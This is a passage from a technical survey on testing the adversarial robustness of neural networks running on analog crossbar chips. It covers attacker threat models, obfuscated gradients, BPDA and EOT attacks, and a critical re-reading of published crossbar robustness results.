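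Reprogramming an analog device replaces its errors, much like changing a key. Kerckhoffs considered it essential that correspondents could change their key, but called this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on during a long campaign. The owner of thousands of analog devices would be in a similar position, since reprogramming them all would be disruptive, and the owner might not know that anyone had measured their errors.

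Read noise passes most of the tests. Carlini and colleagues explicitly accept randomness that the system draws afresh at each run, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. The exception is the slow noise of phase-change devices, which partly carries over from one run to the next. A tester may therefore fairly withhold the next run's noise values. This may not hurt the attacker, who can look for inputs that fool the chip under most values of the noise.

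Physically unclonable functions, or fingerprint circuits, use the same variation. *Unified In‐Memory Hardware Security Enabled by an Entropy Landscape* describes them as one of two building blocks of hardware security, alongside circuits that generate unpredictable numbers from random physical processes. A designer who derives a key from this variation can keep the key inside the chip. Programming errors in an inference chip cannot be kept inside, because they affect the answers it gives users.

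A designer can also add a real key. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, propose a "keyed permutor", a circuit that applies a rearrangement set by a secret key. It is meant to protect the stored weights if someone gets hold of the hardware. In simulations, it added less than 10% to the chip's area, delay and power. If such a circuit could put 64 columns in any order, there would be about $10^{89}$ possible orders, so the designer could estimate how long blind guessing would take. But *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security*, a review, warns that storing a key on the chip does not by itself protect it from attacks that use power, electromagnetic emissions, timing or deliberate faults.

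### Six levels of knowledge

Attackers differ in how much they know about the chip, and each level of knowledge fits a recognisable person.

| Level | Errors the attacker can account for | A realistic person |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the chip | None | Someone who downloads the network and assumes that it runs on a digital processor |
| Knows the technology | Typical sizes of the errors | A remote user who has read the product's data sheet |
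| Has an emulator | Systematic error, as far as the emulator is accurate | A researcher, a competitor, or a customer with the maker's development software |
| Owns a sibling chip | Systematic error, and the spread of the random errors | Anyone who buys the same product |
| Can query the target | The combined effect of all errors on the answers | A remote user or the device's owner |
| Can probe inside the target | Programming error, layer by layer | An insider with the maker's software, or a laboratory that holds the device |

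In practice, an attacker can move through the first three levels easily. Someone who learns that a product uses phase-change memory can download IBM's open-source simulator and adjust it to match published measurements. To reach the next level, they can buy the product. Analog chips use little power, which makes them attractive for small devices, and Islam and colleagues report that concerns about privacy and connectivity are moving AI from data centres into such devices. The attacker may therefore own the device. For example, a driver who wants to fool the camera that checks whether he is awake has the chip in his own car and can take as long as he needs to work on it.

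The levels don't form a strict order, because query access can make up for missing knowledge. A remote user who knows nothing about crossbars can still send the product altered images and keep those that lower the score for the correct class. Those scores reflect the chip's real errors, so the attack adapts to them. An owner may also be able to measure the chip's power consumption, which *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks* (2022) uses to strengthen attacks on single-layer networks.

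Extra information can make an attack worse if it is wrong. In some of the simulations by Roy and colleagues, an attacker with a model of the wrong crossbar did worse than one who assumed exact arithmetic. A sensible attacker would try both, so Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack does best on it. Extra knowledge cannot make the attacker look weaker under this rule.

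The hardware-unaware white-box attacker in the tests by Roy and colleagues knows every weight but cannot query the crossbar. This attacker therefore has more knowledge but less access than the minimum that Athalye and colleagues set.

### The argument that weaker attackers are enough

Several researchers have suggested that tests need not assume so much, because access to analog hardware is hard to get. Roy and colleagues describe the errors inside the chip as "practically inaccessible" to outsiders, and note that the manufacturer may not fully disclose the technology. Lammie and colleagues add the objections described earlier, about expertise, time and inputs that work on only one chip. Neither group relies on this argument alone, since both also tested attackers who knew about the hardware. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

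1. To fool an analog chip, an attacker has to know its errors.
2. Outsiders cannot learn the errors without unusual access and expertise.
3. Realistic attackers do not have that access and expertise.
4. An attacker who does learn one chip's errors can fool only that chip.

If all four hold, a test with a hardware-unaware attacker tells a buyer most of what matters.

The claim that the attacker must know the chip's errors is the weakest of these. In the small crossbar, the uninformed attacker failed only because they stopped as soon as the calculated answer flipped. If they had used the full budget, they would have reached 0.35 V and 0.15 V, which fools the faulty chip too. The fault had changed the size of the scores but not the direction in which to push the voltages. Real networks have more complicated boundaries, and the best direction may change from chip to chip. But an attacker who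 can query the chip does not need to know why its answers differ from the calculated ones. Square attack needs only scores, and the transfer attack on MetaMind's network needed only labels.

Lammie and colleagues reply that even black-box attacks require circuit measurements, because the attacker needs the network's output scores. This is true of a bare research chip, but a finished product may report its scores itself. If the maker hides the scores and limits the number of queries, attacks do become harder, but these restrictions would protect a digital chip in the same way. A threat model should also assume a query limit only if the product enforces one. When Roy and colleagues attacked simulated crossbars, they allowed only 30 queries because the simulation was slow, and an attacker with a real chip would not have that problem.

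The need for expertise and access is a better obstacle to learning the errors themselves, at least the programming errors of a particular chip. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge a respectable case for secrecy in a footnote. They report that some people, especially in military security, would keep a design secret even when its protection does not depend on secrecy, because doing so makes an attack harder and, above all, more likely to be detected. Secrecy helps an analog chip less than a guarded computer, because an attacker can experiment on a device at home, or on a sibling chip bought for the purpose, with little risk of being noticed.

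An attack may still take enough effort to deter people. Engineers call the effort needed to defeat a protection its work factor, and compare it with the attacker's resources. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer and Schroeder thought this idea applied only imperfectly to computers. One difficulty is that any estimate covers only the methods the estimator has thought of. Analog chips have also had little testing on which to base an estimate. Islam and colleagues found that security researchers studying AI chips have concentrated on graphics processors and paid little attention to newer designs, so the lack of published attacks on commercial analog products is weak evidence of how hard such attacks would be.

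Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument in 1883. Some authorities held that a field cipher needed to resist for only three or four hours, because orders lose their value quickly and the army can change its key. He replied that some messages stay valuable for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has solved one message, the enemy can instantly read every later message in the same key. The second point also applies to analog chips. Measuring the errors may take weeks, but the attacker can use the result for one image after another until the owner reprograms the chip or drift makes it inaccurate.

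Whether realistic attackers have access to the chip depends on the product. If the chip is in a guarded data centre, it is reasonable to assume that everyone except insiders lacks access. That assumption is much less reasonable for a device that people take home. The defender can also argue that few attackers have a motive. Carlini and colleagues concede that fooling a self-driving car, the standard example, may matter little in practice because few people would profit from it. This is a reason to expect fewer attacks on any hardware, but not to think that analog hardware resists them better.

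### Whether an attack on one chip scales

The claim that an attack works on only one chip is the strongest part of the argument, and it would matter even if every attacker could measure a chip perfectly. On digital hardware, one altered image can fool every device that runs the same network. If each analog chip needs its own image, and each image costs $500 in measurements and computing, fooling a million cameras costs $500 million.

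How much protection this gives depends on how different the successful images are. Let $q_p(x')$ be the probability that a chip with programming errors $p$ misclassifies the altered input $x'$, taking its read noise into account. For a given original input, an attacker who chooses a new $x'$ for every chip succeeds at best with probability

$$S_{\text{specific}} = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\max_{x'} q_p(x')\right],$$

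while an attacker who has to use the same $x'$ on all chips reaches at best

$$S_{\text{common}} = \max_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_p\left[q_p(x')\right].$$

The common attacker's success rate can never exceed the specific attacker's. Suppose image A always fools two of three chips, image B always fools only the third, and no image fools more than two. The specific attacker, who can choose a different image for each chip, succeeds on all three. The common attacker, who must use the same image on every chip, succeeds on two. Keeping the programming errors secret can therefore protect at most one chip in three from an attacker who knows everything else. In the small crossbar, the same voltages fool both the exact version and the faulty one, so the two attackers do equally well on those versions.

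Experiments by Lammie and colleagues suggest that differences between chips make attacks less effective but don't prevent them. Inputs computed on a software model of the chip fooled the real chip, though less often than inputs computed with measurements of the real chip. An attacker who wants to fool many chips can also account for these differences by searching for an image that works on many simulated chips.

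Attacking each chip may also take less effort. In the IBM experiments, the measurements came through the chip's own software. If a flaw in a product's software exposed the same signals, an attacker could write one program to measure each device and compute an image for it, then run it on as many devices as the flaw let them access. Chip-specific errors would then add computing time but little human work.

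The argument from practicality can support a limited security claim, for example that people without physical access cannot easily fool large numbers of devices. Carlini et al. accept that studying a real-world attacker without direct access to the model requires a different evaluation from studying worst-case behaviour. But the argument cannot support the "intrinsic" or "inherent" robustness claimed in the titles of the papers by Roy et al. and Lammie et al. Those words describe the network on the chip, and making the inputs that fool it harder to find does not reduce their number.

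For a chip in a product on general sale, it is fair to assume by default that the attacker knows the design, owns another chip of the same model, and can query the target as often as the product allows. A test of inherent robustness should also assume that the attacker knows the target's programming errors. A test of security against mass attacks may assume the attacker doesn't know them, provided the testers say so and measure how often an image made to fool one chip also fools another.

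## The difference between hidden gradients and real robustness

Even when the attacker knows all of a chip's errors, a failed attack can mean either that no input within the budget fools the chip or that the search missed one, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The chip is robust only in the first case. Under gradient obfuscation, fooling inputs exist, but the attacker's gradients don't lead to them.

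Analog errors can remove the inputs that fool a chip or just make them harder for an attacker to find. In the small crossbar, the faulty device left no fooling inputs within a budget of 0.04 V. Within 0.05 V, some existed, but the fault caused the attacker to miss them. Lammie and colleagues write that random variation in the conductances is "likely to make the design of an adversarial attack rather difficult", but this describes the search for fooling inputs, and there could be just as many of them as without the variation.

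Read noise complicates the definition, since the same input may fool the chip on one run and not on the next. For random defences, Athalye and colleagues sometimes counted an input as fooling the network only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) instead defines the classifier by its average output over infinitely many runs and estimates that average from a large number of runs.

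### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues sort obfuscated gradients into three types, two of which have close counterparts on analog chips.

| Type | Typical cause in software | Nearest analog effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Rounding or image compression | Rounding in the converters |
| Stochastic | Random changes at run time | Read noise |
| Vanishing or exploding | Long loops of repeated computation | Saturated converters, in part |

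Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some operation has no useful slope. A converter's output is a staircase with zero slope on each step, so the gradient is zero even where a larger change to the input would change the output. Besides hiding gradients, rounding can change which inputs fool the network. According to earlier work cited in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), rounding can improve or degrade robustness depending on the strength of the attack.

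Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the computation. Each gradient an attacker calculates is for one draw of the noise, and the gradient for the next draw may point the other way.

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, because the calculation becomes extremely deep. An ordinary inference chip has no such loop. The closest effect is saturation, where the reading stays at its maximum once a column current exceeds the converter's range, so the gradient is zero.

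Programming error and systematic error don't fit this scheme well. They are fixed on any one chip and, apart from the rounding, leave the chip's function smooth, with good gradients. A hardware-unaware attacker also has good gradients, but for a different network. One could call these gradients shattered, since the definition includes incorrect gradients, but the attackers in the tests by Athalye and colleagues had full access to the defence. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) also reports a source of obfuscation outside the three types. A hardware-unaware attacker mostly needs better measurements, whereas dealing with rounding and noise requires a different way of calculating the gradient.

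Obfuscated gradients were once common in published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two trained the network on adversarial inputs.

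One of the seven, thermometer encoding, is close to what a converter does. It replaces each colour value with a row of bits, with more ones for larger values. A network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the defenders' own attack, but 0% under the new attack with the same budget. Adding adversarial training had raised the reported accuracy to 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

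### Differentiating a substitute

The attack that broke thermometer encoding used backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It works as follows:

1. Run the input forward through the real network, including the operation that has no useful slope.
2. Calculate the gradient backward as usual, but at that operation use the slope of a similar smooth function.
3. Change the input by one PGD step and start again.

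If a defence applies an operation $g$ to the input before the network $f$ sees it, and $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest substitute is a function that leaves its input unchanged. Its slope is 1, so

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Suppose the small crossbar, without its fault, has converters that round each current to the nearest 0.5 microamperes. At 0.3 V and 0.2 V the scores are 9 and 8. Raising the first voltage by a thousandth of a volt changes the currents to 9.01 and 8.02, which still round to 9 and 8, so the measured slope is zero and PGD never changes the voltages. BPDA ignores the rounding when it calculates the slope. The lead of class 1 over class 2 is then $-10V_1 + 20V_2$, so the attacker raises the first voltage and lowers the second. After four steps of 0.01 V, at 0.34 V and 0.16 V, the currents are 8.2 and 8.4, the converters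 return 8 and 8.5, and the answer changes to class 2.

The attack has to run the forward pass through the real network. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. For an analog chip, this favours a hardware-in-the-loop attack, where the chip computes the outputs and a proxy model supplies only the gradients.

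Engineers already train analog hardware by running the forward pass on the physical system and the backward pass on a differentiable digital model, a method that *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) calls physics-aware training. The digital model can be rough. According to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), its gradient only has to point in approximately the same direction as the true one. The same backward calculation gives the gradients for the weights, which training adjusts, and for the input, which an attack adjusts, so someone with the training software already has most of what they need for an attack.

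A weak network can look strong if the attacker computes gradients through a poor substitute for the defence or chip. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that treating a defence as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients works against blurring and JPEG compression, which change the image very little. It is much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use a generative model to clean it up, because they substantially alter even harmless images. For crossbars, the exact matrix product may be a good enough substitute when the errors are small. If the wires heavily distort the sum, an emulator such as GENIEx should give better gradients.

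Such a mistake can persist even after it has been corrected, as it did with BaRT, a defence that applies a random sequence of image transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that BPDA was far weaker against BaRT than an attack that used exact gradients wherever they exist, so the original tests had overstated BaRT's robustness. Yet the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) still ranked it among the best defences of that year. A sensible precaution is to attack each network with several substitute slopes in turn, as *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) does for spiking networks, whose pulses also have no useful slope. Relying only on the substitute used in training can give a false sense of security.

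### Averaging over the noise

The remedy for stochastic gradients is expectation over transformation, or EOT. At each step, the attacker calculates the gradient for $m$ separate draws of the noise and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[L(f(x,z),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(x,z_j),y).$$

Here $z$ is the noise. The method works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. The attacker needs to know how the noise is distributed, but not its value in the next run.

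Since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, what matters is how often that sign is right. If the true entry is $g$ and each draw adds independent bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability is

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|g|\sqrt{m}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a true gradient of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The average of 25 runs gives it 69% of the time, the average of 100 runs 84%, and the average of 400 runs about 98%.

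Plain PGD can get a similar benefit by taking many small steps. If each step has a 54% chance of going in the right direction, 400 steps of one unit move the input value about 32 units in that direction on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The total movement is therefore in the right direction about 94% of the time, provided that the true gradient stays roughly constant throughout. This uses the same 400 gradient calculations as one averaged step.

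In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated earlier attacks on five random defences without EOT, using smaller steps and in some cases more of them. Success rates stayed between 96.1% and 100%. One attack had originally used 30,000 gradient calculations per image, but 200 were enough. Gao and colleagues still recommend EOT for defences with more randomness. A tester who reports only a ten-step attack on a noisy chip has tried neither EOT nor a longer attack with smaller steps.

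Averaging does not remove errors that stay the same on every run. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that when a defence deliberately shifts its outputs in a consistent way, more averaging reduces the variance but leaves the bias. If an attacker's proxy model omits the voltage lost along the wires, averaging 400 noisy runs of it will produce a very precise gradient for the wrong circuit.

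### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of obfuscated gradients:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have run the same attack.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could simply replace the image with one of another class.
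4. Random sampling finds fooling inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second symptom. Its accuracy was 80% under the defenders' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial inputs transferred from another network.

These symptoms can reveal a problem, but researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tried to refute this inference with a counterexample. They chose parametric noise injection, a defence that had passed all five checks. It adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs, and the network learns the strength of the noise during training. This noise resembles read noise in a crossbar.

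They adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 classes of photographs, with and without the noise. They then attacked each network with ten-step PGD from five starting points, and attacked the noisy networks again with EOT over 25 draws. They repeated this with DeiT-S, a network of a different design, on 1,000 classes with five EOT draws. The results below are for noise on the weights, with one strength per layer.

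| Network | Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy by up to ten percentage points. With EOT, every noisy network Popovic and colleagues tried did worse than its noise-free counterpart, and they conclude that the noise harmed robustness. The evidence for harm is slightly weaker than the evidence that the apparent gain disappeared, because the attack on the noisy ResNet-50 used 25 times as many gradient calculations, and a longer attack on the noise-free networks might have lowered their accuracy too.

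The checklist probably missed this because noise slows the attack's search without stopping it. An iterative attack still beats a single step and a larger budget still helps, so every comparison comes out in the expected order even though all the accuracies are too high. The second check is also weak on noisy networks because both attacks it compares may be too weak. Carlini and colleagues note that, among models that defeat gradient-free attacks, randomised ones are the most common. They call their own longer list of recommendations "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Even so, *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) presents the five symptoms in a table as checks passed, three years after Popovic and colleagues published their counterexample.

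For randomised defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest freezing the noise at one value, checking that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. Testers can do this in a simulator of an analog chip but not on the chip itself.

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more demanding check. They keep most of the network but retrain its last layer so that a fooling input certainly exists near each test image, then run the original attack. An attack that misses these planted inputs is too weak to support any claim about the real network. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. In one, the attack found a planted input only 4% of the time. After they corrected a mistake in the code and raised the steps from 20 to 75, it found them all, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed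 ones passed, one of them because the attack worked but its users had aimed it at the wrong label.

### Recent tests of noisy defences

Recent work on noisy defences usually includes EOT, but the results still depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of its layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Building the attack on a version that combined the predictions more simply lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning, including up to 100 noise draws per step, lowered it to 11.3%. Most of the early fall came from the way the defence combined its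 predictions rather than from the noise, so a tester who had added only EOT would have missed much of the weakness.

Attackers can also make mistakes. An error in the first version of that study allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

Even a little averaging can help an attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. Adding random noise to the image gave 39.6% robust accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but 12.1% against one who knew about it and averaged just two draws per step. With JPEG compression as the defence, robust accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are much too large to be chance.

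*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a more favourable case. Its network kept 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that includes EOT, and 81.81% under Square attack. The paper interprets the lower accuracy under AutoAttack as a sign that the gradients are informative. This comparison is weak evidence for a random model because noise hinders Square attack too. The EOT result is stronger evidence.

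EOT may leave some obfuscation in place. Yuezhang and Wei (2025) report in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that PGD with EOT and full gradients reduced a diffusion purifier's robust accuracy from a published 70.64% to about 47%, and that an attack that controlled the randomness reduced it to 16.8%. They divide measured robustness into a genuine part, which survives when the attacker knows the random draw, and a remainder that comes from the mismatch between the attacker's draws and the defender's.

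On an analog chip, that last test would be fair for programming errors, which an attacker can measure, but not for the next run's read noise. The 16.8% therefore doesn't show whether fresh noise still protects a chip once the attacker averages the gradients.

### Whether a slower search is protection

A defender might accept all this and still think it useful to make the attacker work harder. *MOAT* (2026) makes this argument for a defence that resizes images at random and rounds values to protect image classifiers against inputs designed to slow them down. It argues that an attacker who knew about the defence would need EOT, which would take significantly more effort, and that the rounding would make gradients less reliable.

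Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness, and estimates of how much computing an attack needs have a poor record. The designers of one ICLR 2018 defence called an attack over all its random choices "computationally impossible", but EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Gao and colleagues later broke the same defence with 200 gradient calculations per image.

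Adding noise also increases the number of runs an attack needs too slowly to stop a determined attacker. By the sign formula, the number of runs needed for a given reliability is proportional to $(\sigma/g)^2$, so doubling the noise quadruples it, whereas doubling the length of a cipher key squares the number of guesses. A defender who kept adding noise would ruin the network's ordinary accuracy long before the attack needed too many runs to be practical.

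The defender's argument is stronger against an attacker who has no software copy and must query the product. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tests a network with random noise in its internal layers. If the attacker averages ten answers for each candidate input, a limit of 1,000 queries allows only 100 candidates. Averaging helped the attacker, but the noise still gave some protection. Gao, in slides for a talk, also accepts that random defences make black-box attacks harder. That benefit depends on a limit on queries, and an attacker with a good proxy model can average thousands of gradients on their own computer without querying the chip.

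## Attacks with and without knowledge of a simulated crossbar

One way to tell whether an attack failed because the chip is robust or because the attacker was badly informed is to give the attacker the missing information and run the test again. Roy, Ibrayev and colleagues (2020) did this in simulation in *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight*, an early version of the crossbar study cited in previous sections. They attacked image classifiers on exact digital hardware and on three simulated resistive-memory crossbars. Some of their attackers took the crossbar into account and others ignored it.

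### Three crossbars and five attackers

The errors came from GENIEx, the neural-network emulator. It returns the same error every time for the same voltages and conductances, so all the errors in the study were systematic. Roy and colleagues measured their size with a non-ideality factor,

$$\text{NF} = \text{average}\left(\frac{I_{\text{ideal}} - I_{\text{non-ideal}}}{I_{\text{ideal}}}\right),$$

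which is the average share of the exact current that goes missing. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 across the three crossbars, which differed in size and in the resistance of their devices in the conducting state.

The attackers differed in what they knew:

| Attack | Knows the weights | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware, transfer | No | Nothing of the target |
| Unaware, substitute networks | No | Scores from a digital copy |
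| Unaware, PGD | Yes | Scores and internal values of a digital copy |
| Aware, substitute networks | No | Scores from a crossbar |
| Aware, PGD | Yes | Scores and internal values from a crossbar |

The transfer attacker used another network trained on the same images. The substitute attackers trained three new networks on the recorded scores and ran PGD on all three together. The aware attackers used either the same crossbar model as the target or a different one.

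For aware PGD, the attacker ran each image forward through the crossbar, recorded the output of every layer, and calculated the gradient as if the multiplications had been exact. All the attacks used 30 steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1/255. The aware attacker always used the 64 by 64 crossbar at 100 kilohms, which matches the crossbar under attack only in the last row.

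| Target | NF | No attack | Unaware PGD | Aware PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital hardware | 0 | 92.44% | 19.64% | – |
| 64 by 64, 300 kilohms | 0.07 | 90.35% | 17.56% | 43.45% |
| 32 by 32, 100 kilohms | 0.14 | 90.42% | 46.12% | 31.78% |
| 64 by 64, 100 kilohms | 0.26 | 88.34% | 54.98% | 28.84% |

Against the unaware attacker, the least ideal crossbar seemed to add 35 percentage points of robustness. About three quarters of that gain disappeared when the attacker used the same crossbar as the target. Results were similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Accuracy on that crossbar fell from 28.47% to 9.73% when the attacker also used it, compared with 5.78% on digital hardware. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, accuracy fell from 10.30% to 0.80%, compared with 0.40% on digital hardware.

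The substitute attack gave a more dramatic result. With a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, an attacker who had queried a digital copy reduced accuracy to 30.35% on the least ideal crossbar and 18.91% on digital hardware. When the attacker queried the crossbar instead, the crossbar's accuracy fell well below 18.91%, even though the attacker never saw the network's weights. So the crossbar did worse than the digital processor when attackers could query the hardware they were attacking, for reasons that aren't obvious. One such result doesn't prove that crossbars are generally weaker, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that their errors protect the network.

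Even against unaware attackers, the crossbars gave protection only when the changes to the image were very small. Doubling the PGD budget to 2/255 reduced accuracy on the least ideal crossbar from 54.98% to 17.22%, and none of the crossbars helped at larger budgets. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

The errors also gave less protection against cruder attacks. Against images made on a different network, with a budget of 6/255, the least ideal crossbar had an advantage of only 8.6 points on CIFAR-10, and no crossbar had any advantage on ImageNet. Roy and colleagues suggest that the errors help most when an attack depends on an exact estimate of the target. This is plausible, since an attack tuned to fine details of one network loses more when those details change. But the budgets differed between the attacks, so the size of the trend is uncertain.

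Roy and colleagues also compared the crossbars with three software defences, again using unaware attackers. The least ideal crossbar did about as well as reducing each colour value to four bits, which left 55.29%, and worse than randomly switching off internal values, which left 64.26%. The third defence, random resizing and padding, did better than the crossbars on ImageNet. Athalye and colleagues had already broken all three defences in 2018, so these comparisons are weaker evidence for the crossbar than they might seem.

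### An attacker with the wrong crossbar

Roy and colleagues write that an incorrect crossbar model can be worse for an attacker than none. Their example is the 300-kilohm crossbar on CIFAR-10, for which they give an accuracy of 0.60% under the unaware attack and 43.45% under an attack built on the wrong crossbar. The 0.60% is the ImageNet result for that crossbar, quoted by mistake, and their table gives 17.56% for CIFAR-10. The wrong model still made the attack much weaker, but accuracy was 26 percentage points higher instead of 43.

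The claim also doesn't hold for the other mismatched crossbar. Against the 32 by 32 target, the wrong model improved the attack, reducing accuracy from 46.12% to 31.78%. The results were split the same way on CIFAR-100, where the wrong model raised accuracy from 6.53% to 28.21% on the 300-kilohm crossbar but reduced it from 24.22% to 10.86% on the 32 by 32 one.

The non-ideality factors may explain these results. An unaware attacker in effect uses a crossbar with a factor of 0. For the 300-kilohm target, whose factor is 0.07, exact arithmetic is a much closer match than a crossbar with a factor of 0.26. For the 32 by 32 target, whose factor is 0.14, exact arithmetic and the 0.26 crossbar are about equally distant, but the crossbar at least has errors of the same general type as the target's. The substitute attacks also fit this pattern, since images based on the 32 by 32 crossbar worked better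 against the least ideal crossbar than images based on the nearly ideal one.

A poor match probably weakens the attack because errors build up from layer to layer. The networks set negative values to zero after most layers. If the attacker's crossbar loses 26% of the current and the target's loses 7%, different values will become zero on each, and some of the slopes the attacker calculates will belong to paths that are inactive on the target.

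A mismatch matters less in practice than these results suggest, because an attacker can compute one attack with exact arithmetic and another with the crossbar model, then try both. With whichever attack works better, accuracy would be at most 17.56%, 31.78% and 28.84% on the three crossbars.

### What the aware attacks left untried

Even when the attacker's crossbar matched the target's, PGD left 28.84% accuracy, 9 points more than on digital hardware. Roy and colleagues conclude that the crossbar's errors help even when the attacker has full knowledge of the hardware, but their attack didn't use all of that knowledge. It calculated gradients as if multiplication were exact, which amounts to BPDA with an ideal crossbar as the substitute, although the target's currents were 26% too low on average. The attacker could have calculated gradients through GENIEx instead. Until someone tries that,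 28.84% is only an upper limit on the crossbar's robust accuracy.

Square attack needs no gradients, so it should have resolved the question. The later version of the study includes it, but allows the unaware attacker 1,000 queries and the aware attacker 30. One of those 30 goes to the initial stripes, leaving 29 to try squares. The aware attacker therefore has more knowledge but fewer queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

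In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) found, oddly, that knowledge of the crossbar made PGD weaker. They simulated crossbars with wire resistance and a random error of 10% in each conductance. They computed some adversarial images on the original software network and others on the network with all the crossbar's errors included, so the aware attacker knew even the random errors. They measured adversarial loss, which is the accuracy without an attack minus the accuracy under attack. For a 16 by 16 crossbar on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the loss was 74.79 points under the unaware attack and 71.78 under the aware one. The software network's loss was 83.66 points.

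An attacker who knows the crossbar can also run the unaware attack, so the aware attack can only have done less damage because its search was poor. Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the crossbar's advantage to gradient obfuscation, which is a reason to improve the attack before calling the network robust.

Adversarial loss can also make an inaccurate network look robust. Suppose an attack reduces a digital network's accuracy from 90% to 5% and a chip's from 75% to 1%. The chip is less accurate both with and without the attack, but its loss is smaller, at 74 points against 85. Something like this probably happened here. Raising the budget sixteenfold, to 32/255, increased the software network's loss by only about 3 points, which suggests that the smallest budget had already brought its accuracy close to its minimum. The crossbar's loss may therefore be smaller mostly because its own errors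 had already lowered its accuracy before the attack.

### Networks trained on adversarial images

Neither of these studies trained its networks on adversarial images. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether crossbar errors add robustness beyond that from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed within a chosen budget. They used the two less ideal crossbars from the earlier study. All their attackers were unaware of the crossbar. The white-box attacker knew the weights but assumed exact arithmetic, and the black-box attacker queried a digital copy of the network.

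Adversarial training made the networks more sensitive to the crossbar's errors. Without any attack, moving to the 64 by 64 crossbar cost ordinary networks 6.4 points of accuracy on average and adversarially trained ones 10.3. To find out why, Tao and colleagues calculated several measures of how noise passes through a network. One of them, the layer cushion, is the smallest value over all test images of

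$$\mu_i = \frac{\lVert A^i \phi(x^{i-1}) \rVert}{\lVert A^i \rVert_F \, \lVert \phi(x^{i-1}) \rVert}.$$

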